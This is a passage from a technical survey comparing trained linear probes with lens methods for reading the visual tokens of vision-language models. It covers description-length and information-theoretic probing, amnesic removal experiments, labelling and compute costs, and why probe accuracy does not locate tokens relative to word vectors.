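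where $S$ is the number of blocks and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

In an invented example with 1,000 patches and two classes, the probe learns the real labels quickly and the control labels slowly. For simplicity, the example assumes that the probe gives every correct label within a block the same probability.

| Labels sent | Probability, real labels | Bits | Probability, control labels | Bits |
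|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 0.95 | 15 | 0.60 | 147 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.95 | 44 | 0.80 | 193 |
| Total | | 174 | | 541 |

After training on all 1,000 labels, the probe might reach the same accuracy on both sets. The code for the control labels is still three times as long, because the probe needed many more examples to reach that accuracy.

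Voita and Titov trained an MLP probe with two intermediate layers on ELMo's layer 0, which contains word vectors before any context is added. The probe was less accurate on real tags (93.7%) than on random ones (96.3%). This makes sense because a word's real tag can depend on the sentence, while its random tag never changes. But the real tags took only 173 kilobits to send with the online code, compared with 302 for the random ones. A second method, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave 163 and 267 kilobits. It also removed units that the probe did not need, leaving 33 and 49 units in the two intermediate layers for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones.

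Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 comparison with ten versions of the probe. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. This stability gives code length a practical advantage over selectivity, which depends heavily on the choice of probe.

The online code should work for visual tokens with few changes, since it only requires training the usual probe on growing subsets of the data. Each block should contain whole images, for the same reason that the training and test sets should.

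### Is a better probe just a better estimate?

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes the property or has merely learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call this a false dichotomy. On their view, probing should estimate the mutual information between the hidden state $h$ and the property $z$:

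$$I(z; h) = H(z) - H(z \mid h)$$

The entropy $H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the label $z$ before anyone sees the hidden state $h$, and $H(z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody knows $H(z \mid h)$ exactly, but the expected cross-entropy of any probe on new data is at least as large. Subtracting the probe's expected cross-entropy from $H(z)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information between $z$ and $h$.

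For two equally common classes, the label entropy $H(z)$ is 1 bit. If a linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits on a large set of new images, the hidden states contain at least about 0.6 bits of information about the label. An MLP with a cross-entropy of 0.2 bits would raise that lower bound to about 0.8 bits. The higher bound is closer to the true amount, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is also part of how people learn words.

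Testing a probe on images kept out of its training is a good answer to the suspicion that the probe produces the property by itself. For a new image, the probe's only information about the label comes from the hidden state and from what is true of such images in general. However complex the probe is, it cannot exceed the accuracy that this information allows.

A probe can still compute something that the VLM never computes. In the earlier example of bananas and cherries, the hidden state contained everything the MLP needed, but the VLM itself may not make the same comparison between fruit and colour in any layer.

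Pimentel and colleagues also reach a conclusion that makes mutual information a less attractive goal. They assumed that BERT, a language model from Google, never gives two sentences the same vectors. Its vectors for a sentence then contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. Likewise, if no two images produce the same 576 visual tokens, those tokens contain as much information about any object as the pixels do, even if the network is untrained. A researcher with a perfect probe would therefore learn only about the images, not about the VLM.

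Their experiments show how far real probes are from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, a table that gives each word one fixed vector, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 MLPs and kept the best. BERT did better in only five languages and slightly worse in the others. In theory BERT's representations can't contain less information than the fixed vectors, so the worse results must come from the difficulty of training the probes.

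Pimentel and colleagues accept that other researchers may really want to measure ease of extraction, and call for a precise definition of it. Description length is a reasonable candidate. A long code with high final accuracy would mean that information about the property is present but poorly organised. If the code is short, the hidden states have a clear structure for the property that later layers could use, though the VLM may still not use it.

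### Removing what the probe found

The direct way to find out whether a model uses a property is to remove it and watch the model's behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the direction it relied on from every hidden state. For a single direction $w$, the operation is

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

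In the earlier example of cars and roads, the probe's weights for "car" were (1, 0.5) and patch A had the hidden state (1.5, 1.0). Their inner product is 2 and $\|w\|^2$ is 1.25, so the new hidden state is (1.5, 1.0) − 1.6 × (1, 0.5) = (−0.1, 0.2). After removal, the inner product with the weights is 0 for this patch and all the others, so the old probe gives every patch the same score and labels it "road".

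A new probe might still find the property in another direction, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the procedure until a new linear probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors from BERT's last layer to the step that predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, because in this experiment it could see the word it had to predict. The table gives percentages, except for the number of directions.

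| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
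| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probe detected the start of a phrase far better than guessing, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions at all. Removing the coarse part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. The probe's weights were fitted entirely to outside labels, and its accuracy alone would not have shown that the part-of-speech directions matter to BERT's predictions while the phrase-start directions hardly do.

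The evidence is weaker in some rows than in others. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them for grammatical relations left only 30. Random removal was nearly as destructive, so the 5-point difference is weak evidence about grammar in particular. Elazar and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the target word hidden from BERT, as it mostly was during training. Word prediction accuracy then started at 57.7%. It fell to 56.9% after they removed information about phrase starts and 56.2% after they removed information about phrase ends, compared with 57.5% and 57.3% for random removal. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to predict a hidden word.

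### What removal can miss

If behaviour stays the same after a removal, the model may still use the property. The procedure removes only what linear probes can find, and a later layer could use the rest nonlinearly. The model may also have used the property before the layer where the researcher removed it. Elazar and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the phrase-boundary result.

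If behaviour gets worse after a property is removed, the loss of that property may not be the reason. Cars usually stand on roads, so removing the directions for "road" may also remove some evidence of cars. To check for side effects, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back to the model as an extra input and retrained the final step. This restored word prediction for most properties, but when grammatical relations had been removed, word prediction recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure had evidently destroyed other information as well. An altered hidden state may also be unlike anything the later layers received in training, which could itself cause errors. Removing random directions controls for this only roughly, because they may carry less of the hidden states' variation than the directions a probe selects.

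Visual tokens complicate removal experiments because the same property can be encoded in several places. Neo and colleagues had to overwrite the tokens around an object as well as the object's own tokens before the object usually disappeared from LLaVA-1.5's output. Removing "red" only from the tokens on a traffic light may therefore leave enough information nearby for the model to answer correctly. The layer matters too. If the colour has already reached the text positions by layer 15, removing it from the image positions at layer 20 may have no effect. A negative result would be convincing only if the researcher removed the property from all image positions and at several layers, starting early.

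Researchers can run removal tests on any direction, whether it comes from a probe or a lens. The tests are necessary for lenses too, because the model may not use a word that a lens finds in a visual token.

### An image classifier's own class matrix

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of readout comes from image classifiers and predates most work on visual tokens in VLMs. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) studies vision transformers (ViTs) that are similar in design to LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder but assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes. Most of these ViTs have an extra position, the class token, which gathers information from the patches. The model multiplies the final class token by a class matrix $E$, which has one row per class, and outputs the class with the highest score.

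Vilas and colleagues applied the same matrix to the image tokens, much as the logit lens applies $W_U$. After the last block (a ViT layer), the correct class had the highest score for 52% to 90% of image tokens, depending on the model.

| Model | Image tokens with the correct class on top (%) |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 72.6 |
| ViT-B/16, pre-training with better labels | 78.5 |
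| ViT with a module that aligns tokens to the classes | 79.6 |
| ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR100 | 90.4 |
| ViT-B/16 that averages its image tokens instead of using a class token | 52.1 |

The range partly reflects differences in the task. CIFAR100 has 100 classes, while the other models were trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000. When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between the image tokens of ViT-B/32, the share of tokens that ranked the correct class first fell from 60.7% to 0.12%, so a token's class comes largely from the rest of the image. Even outside the labelled object, 56% of tokens ranked the correct class first, compared with 72% on the object.

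These readings are intrinsic, but in most of the models they cannot affect the answer, because no later step uses the image tokens from the last block. The exception is the model that averages its image tokens, which has the lowest share in the table. LLaVA-1.5 also makes no use of its visual tokens after layer 32. A readout can therefore take its weights from the model and still decode information that the model does not use.

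The model also learned its class matrix from human labels, in this case those on the ImageNet photographs. The matrix differs from a probe because the classifier multiplies by it to produce an answer, and this is a better reason to call it intrinsic than the absence of labels.

Vilas and colleagues argue that a probe can succeed using features the classifier does not use. To test this, they trained a separate linear probe for every token position and layer of ViT-B/32, using ten labelled images per class. In some of the inner layers, the probes identified the class more accurately than the class matrix did. They then ranked the image tokens by how well the probes identified the class from them and removed tokens step by step, once starting with the lowest-ranked and once with the highest-ranked. If the classifier relied mainly on the highest-ranked tokens, its accuracy would stay high in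 the first case and drop quickly in the second. The probes' scores did not significantly predict how much the classifier relied on a token.

They compared this with a ranking from their own method, which did predict it. The area under the accuracy curve was 83.6% when they removed the least important tokens first and 41.3% when they removed the most important first. With the least important removed first, ViT-B/32 could lose up to 60% of its image tokens without becoming less accurate.

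However, the two rankings measure different things. The probes' ranking depends on how clearly each image token identifies the class, but a token can identify it very clearly and still be dispensable when many others do the same. For the other ranking, Vilas and colleagues multiplied the class token, not the image tokens, by the class matrix $E$. They then computed the loss for the class of interest and measured how it would change if the class token attended more to each image token. This derivative already estimates each image token's influence on the answer, so it unsurprisingly predicts influence better.

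The experiment is therefore good evidence that a probe's success on a token is a poor indicator of the token's importance. It does not show that the class matrix would be a better indicator. Testing that would require ranking the tokens by their own class-matrix scores, or computing the derivative with a probe in place of $E$.

### Why earlier probes on single tokens did poorly

The 60.7% for ViT-B/32 seems to conflict with an earlier result. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens of a ViT-B/32 with a class token, and the probes did poorly even in the higher layers. In a version of the model that averages its image tokens instead, probes on single tokens did well in the higher layers, and one token was about as good as all of them together. Raghu and colleagues suggest that image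 tokens stay tied to their own location when the model classifies from a separate class token.

| | Raghu and colleagues | Vilas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the model | Mainly JFT-300M, a different collection from the test images | ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuning on ImageNet's 1,000 classes |
| Readout | Linear probe, fitted by least squares | The model's class matrix |
| Labelled images behind the readout | 10 per class | The model's full fine-tuning set |
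| Image tokens with a class token | Poor at all layers | 60.7–72.6% correct in the three standard models |
| Image tokens without a class token | Good in higher layers | 52.1% correct |

Any of the first three differences could lower the probes' scores. A ViT fine-tuned on ImageNet has learned to separate exactly the classes in the test, while one trained on JFT-300M has not. Ten images per class are also very few for a probe that must use a single patch to distinguish 1,000 classes. Vilas and colleagues used equally small probes on their fine-tuned model and found that they outperformed the class matrix in some layers, which suggests that the model's training matters a great deal. The poor accuracy in the earlier study is therefore weak evidence against probes in general.

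The two studies differ on which kind of model has more informative image tokens. With probes, the model without a class token did better, but with the class matrix it had the lowest share. The readout alone may not explain this, because the models also differ.

Both studies are historical background, since neither model contains a language model or a projector. A fair comparison in a VLM would take one direction for "red" from a probe and another from a lens, remove each separately from all image positions at the same layer, and count how often the model changes its answer to a question about the traffic light.

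## What a probe costs in labels and training

The complaint that probes need extra labels and training covers four separate requirements. Someone has to label the patches. The researcher has to fix the list of classes before training. Every property, layer and model needs its own probe. A probe's score also means little without controls, which require more probes.

### Computation and storage

A linear probe that sorts LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens into the 80 object classes of COCO needs 4,096 weights and one bias for each class, or 80 × 4,096 + 80 = 327,760 parameters. A set of 33 probes, one for the projector's output and one for each of the 32 layers, has 10.8 million parameters, less than 0.2% as many as the language model.

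Training the probes takes little computation. A set of 5,000 images yields 2.88 million visual tokens, and one training pass over all of them at one layer takes roughly 4 trillion arithmetic operations. Running a single image through the language model takes about 8 trillion. Ten passes at every layer would therefore add only about 3% to the computation needed to run the 5,000 images through the model. Reading those images with a lens also requires running them through the model.

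Storage is the larger burden. In 16-bit form each number takes two bytes, so the visual tokens of 5,000 images take

$$5{,}000 \times 576 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 23.6 \text{ GB}$$

per layer, or about 780 GB for the input and 32 layers. Models that accept larger images need more. LLaVA-1.6-7B produces up to 2,304 visual tokens per image, according to *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026), and at that size the total would be about 3.1 TB.

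Researchers rarely need to store every patch, because neighbouring patches often show the same object. Keeping 20 patches per image reduces the total to about 27 GB. Choosing them by class is better than choosing at random, since a random sample would contain few patches of small objects such as forks. For properties of the whole image, a single vector may be enough. *Line of Sight* (2025) averaged the hidden states over all image positions of LLaVA-NeXT before training its probes. The same approach on LLaVA-1.5 would take about 1.4 GB for 5,000 images.

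### How the number of probes grows

Kawasaki and colleagues trained four probes at each layer, or 256 for a 64-layer model. *Seeing Beyond Redundancy* uses a separate probe for every token position, so the number of probes grows much faster. Even with linear probes, applying this design to 80 classes on LLaVA-1.5 would take about 6 billion weights, nearly as many as the language model has. Separate probes make sense for testing whether particular positions specialise, but one probe shared by all positions is enough for most other purposes.

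Controls increase the number of probes to train. For the COCO probe, a researcher might train 33 more probes on shuffled labels, 33 on an untrained copy of the network, one on raw pixels and one on grid position, for a total of 101 instead of 33.

None of these controls requires new human labels, and only the untrained network requires a new set of hidden states. Choosing a control that suits image patches is harder, and more computing power does not help.

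### What the lenses need

The logit lens and the embedding lens need only the model's weights, so a researcher can use them immediately. They take more computation to apply than a trained probe, because in LLaVA-1.5 they compare each hidden state with 32,064 vectors, about 400 times as many as an 80-class probe does. This is still a small amount of computation for modern hardware.

LatentLens also needs a collection of stored hidden states. Krojer and colleagues report that running about 3 million phrases through a language model took about 2 hours of GPU time, and that the whole process, including building the search index, took about 13 hours. The index takes up 26 GB. Once it is loaded, finding the nearest neighbours takes about 29 milliseconds per image.

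A much smaller index works nearly as well. On three of their models, Krojer and colleagues found fitting words for 72% of visual tokens with the full index, 67% with a random 1% of it (about 250 MB), and 58% with 0.1%. The smaller indexes also give less precise descriptions because they contain fewer phrases for each word.

| Readout | Labelled images | Preparation | Storage | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
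| Linear probe for COCO classes | Needed for training and testing | Run the images through the VLM, then train | 780 GB for all visual tokens of 5,000 images, 27 GB for 20 per image | 80 classes |
| Logit or embedding lens | None | None | None beyond the model | 32,064 vocabulary items |
| LatentLens | None | About 13 hours | 26 GB, or 250 MB for 1% of the collection | Words in the stored phrases |

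An index can work for every VLM that uses the same unchanged language model. Krojer and colleagues needed three indexes for their nine trained models, whereas a researcher using probes would have to train a new set for each model. This advantage disappears when training on images changes the language model's weights. Krojer and colleagues built a new index for Qwen2-VL-7B from its changed language model, and LLaVA-1.5 needs its own for the same reason.

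Some lenses also need training. The tuned lens applies a trained correction to the hidden state before it uses the unembedding matrix. Krojer and colleagues trained one correction per layer on 2,000 images, with the model's final-layer output as the target, so they needed no labels. For a language model of width 4,096, each correction has about 16.8 million weights, 51 times as many as the 80-class probe. With these corrections, the share of interpretable visual tokens rose from 7.1% to 8.9% in one model and fell in the other three, in one case from 34.3% to 25.2%.

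### Checking what a lens returns

A lens produces words without labels, but checking whether the words are right takes human or automated judgement. Krojer and colleagues made 24,300 calls to GPT-5, one for each combination of three lenses, 100 patches, nine layers and the nine models they trained. They used only 100 patches to limit the cost. They also labelled 1,020 cases by hand, with an average of 1.8 people per case, and say that developing the automated judge took about three months.

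So many calls were necessary because a lens can return different words at every layer of every model, and each new set of words needs a new judgement. A probe's labels are reusable. Once someone has outlined a car in a photograph, the outline can be used to score probes at every layer of any VLM, even if the models divide the image into different patches. If GPT-5 is reliable enough to judge words, it could also label patches for a probe. The same 24,300 calls would label about 300 patches for each COCO class, though the probe would then learn some of GPT-5's mistakes.

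Lenses have also needed costly annotation outside VLMs. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) studied text-to-image systems by generating pictures from intermediate layers of the text encoder, so that people could see what each layer had encoded. They object to probes partly because detailed properties, such as the visual features of one animal species, require costly annotation. But their own evaluation required answers to about 66,560 questions about the generated pictures. GPT-4V gave 37% of these answers, which leaves roughly 42,000 for the human annotators. Toker and colleagues acknowledge that their lens needs annotation to support large-scale conclusions.

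Later users of a lens can rely on its published evaluation only for averages. If 68% of visual tokens have at least one fitting word, about a third have none, and the lens does not indicate which ones. Fan and colleagues needed no judge because they accepted only the exact COCO label, but this scoring again requires a fixed list of classes.

### Why the fixed list matters most

Unlike a probe, a lens can return a word that nobody thought to test for. For example, LatentLens described a patch on a church tower as "large tower with clocks". COCO has a class for clocks but none for towers. A probe trained on COCO's 80 classes gives probabilities that add up to 1, so it must assign the stonework to one of those classes, perhaps "clock". Adding a "none of these" class would avoid the false label, but it would not show that the patch is part of a tower.

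More computing power or more photographs with the same labels would not add words to the probe's list. Adding "tower" takes only 4,097 more parameters per layer, but someone has to outline the towers in the training images, including those that already have COCO labels. Otherwise, the probe would learn that unlabelled towers belong to "none of these". A researcher needs only more text to add words to LatentLens.

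The difference matters most in exploratory work. Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to a picture of apples and found numbers on background patches. Probably no one would have trained a probe to look for them. But after seeing signs of a property with a lens, a researcher can label images for it and use a probe to measure how reliably it can be decoded.

De Senneville and colleagues tested readouts on new classes, using the VLM Qwen3-VL-4B. They fitted a linear probe on the four most common object names in their data, then tested the other methods on 1,313 names not used for fitting. They could not score the probe on these names because none was among its classes. The embedding lens, which has an open list of names, chose the right one for 10.6% of objects, compared with 28.5% for the VLM's own answers.

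Lenses are also limited to a list of possible outputs, although their lists are much longer than a probe's. LatentLens can only return words from its stored phrases, which describe everyday photographs. Krojer and colleagues caution that it may work less well on specialised scientific images or scenes from non-Western cultures.

### How many labels a probe needs

The same experiments by de Senneville and colleagues show that the number of labels a probe needs depends heavily on the property. For each type of property, they took the four most common classes and fitted a linear probe on 16 labelled objects per class, or 64 in total. The probe received the average of an object's visual tokens at the language model's input. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent. Random guessing among the four classes would score 25%.

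| Property | Linear probe | Embedding lens | VLM's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object name | 86.8 | 61.4 | 82.3 |
| Activity | 80.3 | 53.3 | 90.2 |
| Material | 63.6 | 64.5 | 89.5 |
| Colour | 55.0 | 51.7 | 90.0 |
| Shape | 51.9 | 41.3 | 74.2 |

With 64 labelled objects, the probe named objects more accurately than the VLM did. It was much weaker on colour, where it barely outperformed the embedding lens. De Senneville and colleagues think this is because object identity is prominent in visual tokens. With only a few examples, a probe for "red" may learn to recognise the kinds of object that happened to be red. The total number of labelled objects was slightly higher than 64, because the researchers used additional ones to choose the strength of the penalty on large weights.

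More labels can improve the direction a probe finds, but they do not always help. In a second test, de Senneville and colleagues added the difference between two of the probe's directions to an object's visual tokens, for example to make the VLM call a red object blue. This changed the VLM's answer to the intended colour in 26% of cases with 16 labelled objects per class, and in 57% with 256 per class. For object names, success fell from 9.7% to 5.0% with the same increase in labels.

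Many properties have fewer than 256 examples. De Senneville and colleagues used a dataset of 261,000 photographed objects, with 620 attributes and about 927,000 annotations. Even there, the median concept had only 94 training examples, and 50 of the 620 attributes had too few examples for a probe with 16 positive and 16 negative cases.

A probe can easily memorise 94 examples when each hidden state has 2,560 numbers, as in Qwen3-VL-4B. Only its accuracy on new images is informative, so some of the examples have to be kept for testing, which leaves fewer for training. If the researcher keeps 30 of the 94 for testing and the probe classifies 80% of them correctly, the standard error of that accuracy is about 7 percentage points.

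Decoder-as-a-Probe, the alternative that de Senneville and colleagues propose, needs fewer labels but more computation. The researcher asks the VLM a question, such as which word best describes an object's colour, and uses derivatives to approximate how the answer depends on the visual tokens. The result works like a linear probe for any single vocabulary item. With 16 images per class, it reached 72.5% on colour, compared with 55.0% for the trained probe. An open question took 185 seconds per image on a Tesla V100, an older GPU, so 64 images would take more than three hours. A yes-or-no question took 0.37 seconds per image.

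This method still needs some labels. When de Senneville and colleagues fitted it on randomly chosen objects instead of known positive and negative examples, its average accuracy on yes-or-no questions about attributes fell from 73.7% to 66.7%. Random objects rarely have a given attribute, so a researcher studying a rare attribute still has to find examples of it.

### When the complaint holds

Needing labels is a minor drawback of probes for common object classes, because COCO and ADE20K already provide object outlines. Using them takes a modest amount of extra work and lets a researcher score the probe against ground truth. A lens can't be scored this way until someone checks the words it produces.

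Labels are also easy to get for properties that a program can generate. *Seeing Beyond Redundancy* used a script to draw 8,220 images of coloured shapes on a white background, with between 1 and 200 objects in each. The script chose every shape, colour and size, so nobody had to label the images by hand. Results on such simple pictures may not carry over to photographs, though. The paper could not repeat its colour probes on COCO, which does not label the colours of objects, so it probed other properties there, such as the main category of object and whether the image contained a person.

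Needing labels is a drawback of probes for rare attributes and fine distinctions in photographs, because a researcher may have to collect and label hundreds of examples before training a useful probe. The drawback is greatest when the researcher does not yet know which property to look for, since no existing dataset can supply labels for it.

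## Why probe accuracy does not locate visual tokens in the embedding space

A probe for "car" could be equally accurate whether the visual tokens on cars lie near the word vector for "car" or far from it, because training and scoring a probe do not involve word vectors.

### The same accuracy in different places

Suppose someone replaces every visual token $h$ with $Ah$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix, $A^{-1}$, can undo its effect. Multiplying by $A$ might rotate, stretch or skew the whole set of tokens. A linear probe that used the weights $w_c$ for class $c$ can now use $A^{-\top}w_c$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of $A^{-1}$, and keep its bias:

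$$(A^{-\top} w_c)\cdot(Ah) + b_c = w_c^\top A^{-1}A\,h + b_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

Every patch gets the same scores as before, so the predictions are the same. The argument also works in reverse, so no linear probe on the new tokens can beat the best one on the old tokens, and the best possible linear accuracy is unchanged. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) makes the same observation about the lowest loss a linear probe can reach, and notes that cosine similarity lacks this property.

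For a two-dimensional example, suppose the word vectors for "cat" and "dog" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and visual tokens are (2, 0) on cats and (0, 2) on dogs. The embedding lens labels every patch correctly, and so does a linear probe with weights (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". Now let $A$ swap the two coordinates of every visual token.

| | Cat patch | Dog patch | Embedding lens | Old probe | Retrained probe |
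|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After the swap | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

After the swap, the visual token for a cat patch points exactly towards "dog", so the lens gets every patch wrong. Retraining gives the probe the weights (0, 1) for "cat" and (1, 0) for "dog". The cat patch then scores 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", as it did before the swap.

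Visual tokens can also be far from both words. If we add two coordinates that are zero for "cat" and "dog", and move the visual tokens to (0, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2), their cosine similarity with both words is 0. The lens then does no better than chance, while a retrained probe still reaches 100%.

The cosine similarities between visual tokens are the same in all three arrangements, so comparing patches with each other, as Fu and colleagues did, does not locate them relative to words either. A more complex probe, such as an MLP, does not help, because its first step multiplies the hidden state by a trained matrix, which can absorb $A^{-1}$.

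The swap would change the VLM's answers, because its later layers have fixed weights. If those layers turn vectors near (1, 0) into the answer "cat", the VLM would label the swapped cat a dog, and a retrained probe would not reveal the error.

### When the invariance is only approximate

The proof assumes that training finds the best weights and that nothing penalises large ones. If $A$ shrinks one coordinate to a tenth, the probe needs a weight ten times larger to get the same scores, and the usual penalty on squared weights becomes 100 times larger for that weight. The probe may then use that coordinate less and lose accuracy. *Characterizing the invariances of learning algorithms using category theory* (2019) proves that the units of the inputs don't matter in ordinary linear regression but do in ridge regression, which adds this penalty.

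With a penalty on the squared weights, the invariance remains exact for rotations and reflections because they leave the sum of squares unchanged. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights preserves the invariance for reorderings of the coordinates but not for all rotations (*Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, 2020). Swapping "cat" and "dog" is a reordering, so the example holds with either penalty.

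Stopping a probe's training early can also make its accuracy depend on how the hidden states are linearly transformed. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), gradient training from random Gaussian weights behaves the same way after the inputs are rotated, but not after an arbitrary linear map. Standardising the hidden states undoes any stretching of individual coordinates, but not a skew that mixes them.

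In practice, a probe's accuracy can depend somewhat on the scale and shape of the set of visual tokens, but it does not depend on where the word vectors are.

### A lens as a probe with fixed weights

Although a probe's accuracy does not predict a lens's accuracy, it does limit it. Suppose a researcher restricts a lens to a list of class names, each of which is a single vocabulary item, and takes the highest-scoring name as the prediction. The embedding lens then ranks the classes by

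$$\frac{W_E[t_c]}{\|W_E[t_c]\|}\cdot h,$$

where $t_c$ is the name of class $c$. The norm of $h$ is missing because it is the same for every class. This is a linear classifier with fixed weights and no bias. The logit lens is one too, with the rows of $W_U$ as weights. In LLaMA-type models, the final rescaling divides the hidden state by one positive number, which cannot change the ranking, and multiplies each entry by a fixed weight, which the rows can absorb.

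This is why Krojer and colleagues call such lenses unsupervised linear probes. Training a linear probe searches over all possible weights and biases, including those of each lens, so the most accurate linear probe is at least as accurate as either lens on the same distribution of images. The class matrix that Vilas and colleagues applied to image tokens is also a fixed linear readout, so it can't be more accurate than the best linear probe either.

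A trained probe can still do worse than a lens if it has few training examples, as the probe of de Senneville and colleagues did on materials. Training also minimises cross-entropy rather than the number of errors, and the weights with the lowest cross-entropy aren't always the most accurate. The guarantee no longer applies if the test images differ from the training images.

LatentLens has many reference vectors for the same word and uses the best match, so its score for a class is the maximum of several linear functions. It can therefore recognise a class whose visual tokens form two separate clusters with another class between them, which a linear probe may be unable to do.

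### What the gap measures

The difference in accuracy between a well-trained linear probe and a lens restricted to the same class names estimates how much information is present but does not lie along the directions of those words. In the comparison by de Senneville and colleagues, the probe was 25 points ahead of the embedding lens on object names but only 3 points ahead on colour. A better-trained probe might have widened the gap for colour, since their colour probe improved as a steering tool when it had more labels. The small gap therefore does not show that colour lies along word directions.

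Poorly chosen class names can also make the gap too large. In one picture, Neo and colleagues found that the logit lens returned the words for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean. A test restricted to English names might count such a patch as a failure, even though its visual token matches a word with the right meaning.

Some lenses also favour certain words whatever the input. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared the average probability of each vocabulary item under the logit lens with its average probability in the final output of GPT-Neo-2.7B, a text model. The two distributions differed by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the final outputs of a small and a much larger model from one family differed by less than 0.01 bits. A researcher could check how much of the gap between probe and lens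 accuracy comes from this effect by keeping the lens's weights and training only one bias per class.

Visual tokens may not be close to the right words even when the gap is small. If the list contains only "cat" and "dog", a cat token with a cosine of 0.03 to "cat" and 0.02 to "dog" counts as correct, even if thousands of other vocabulary items are closer. To locate the token, the researcher has to rank "cat" against the whole vocabulary.

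*Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) treats good logit-lens performance as more informative than good probe accuracy, because a probe with thousands of inputs can often solve an easy task. It adds that the answer may still be decodable from a layer where the logit lens performs poorly. For example, in Veikherman and colleagues, the logit lens returned "plate", "white" and "round" for visual tokens on a plate only from the middle layers onward, but this is little evidence about whether earlier layers encoded its shape or colour.

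### Decodable, but not along word directions

Some real models have a large gap between linear decodability and cosine similarity. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) tested whether the hidden states of three text models distinguish 30 personas. The scores below are areas under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The nearest-neighbour method classifies a hidden state by the labels of the hidden states most similar to it.

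| Model family | Linear probe | Nearest neighbours by cosine | The same, using ten directions from the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Qwen | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Mistral | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Keeping only ten directions derived from the probe's weights, out of 4,096 dimensions, closed more than half of the gap. Persona had little effect on the full cosine similarity because the other dimensions dominated that similarity. A lens that uses cosine similarity on visual tokens could fail in the same way, but this experiment compared hidden states with each other, not with word vectors.

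*Line of Sight* provides closer evidence from a VLM, LLaVA-NeXT 7B. Linear probes on the averaged visual tokens recognised the 1,000 ImageNet classes about as well as classifiers trained on the outputs of self-supervised vision encoders. The paper then compared ways of changing the model's descriptions. One was to subtract the average hidden state for one class from the average for another and add the difference to every visual token. When this method was used to steer a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic.

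Steering with directions taken from text worked no better than steering with random vectors. This was true of both the difference between two class names' rows in $W_U$ and the difference between the names' hidden states at the layer being steered. The visual tokens therefore contained class information that a linear probe could decode and that the model responded to, but the directions that changed the answer were not the model's directions for the class names.

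This result may partly depend on the choice of layer. Because early visual tokens tend to resemble words from deeper layers, a class name's hidden state from a deeper layer might have steered better. The unembedding rows had a similar disadvantage because they belong to the end of the network. When *Line of Sight* set all visual tokens to zero after layer 12, the model's descriptions remained coherent, which suggests the model had mostly finished using them by then.

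### A trained map before the unembedding

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues is partly a lens and partly a probe. It keeps the unembedding matrix but first applies a trained matrix $M_l$ and a trained vector $c_l$ to the hidden state:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(M_l h + c_l)$$

The map is meant to correct for features that change direction between layer $l$ and the output. It starts as the identity, so before training the tuned lens gives the same output as the logit lens.

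Its training target is the model's own final output at the same position. If $p$ is the final probability distribution over the vocabulary and $q_l$ is the tuned lens's distribution at layer $l$, training minimises the average of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_l) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q_l(t)},$$

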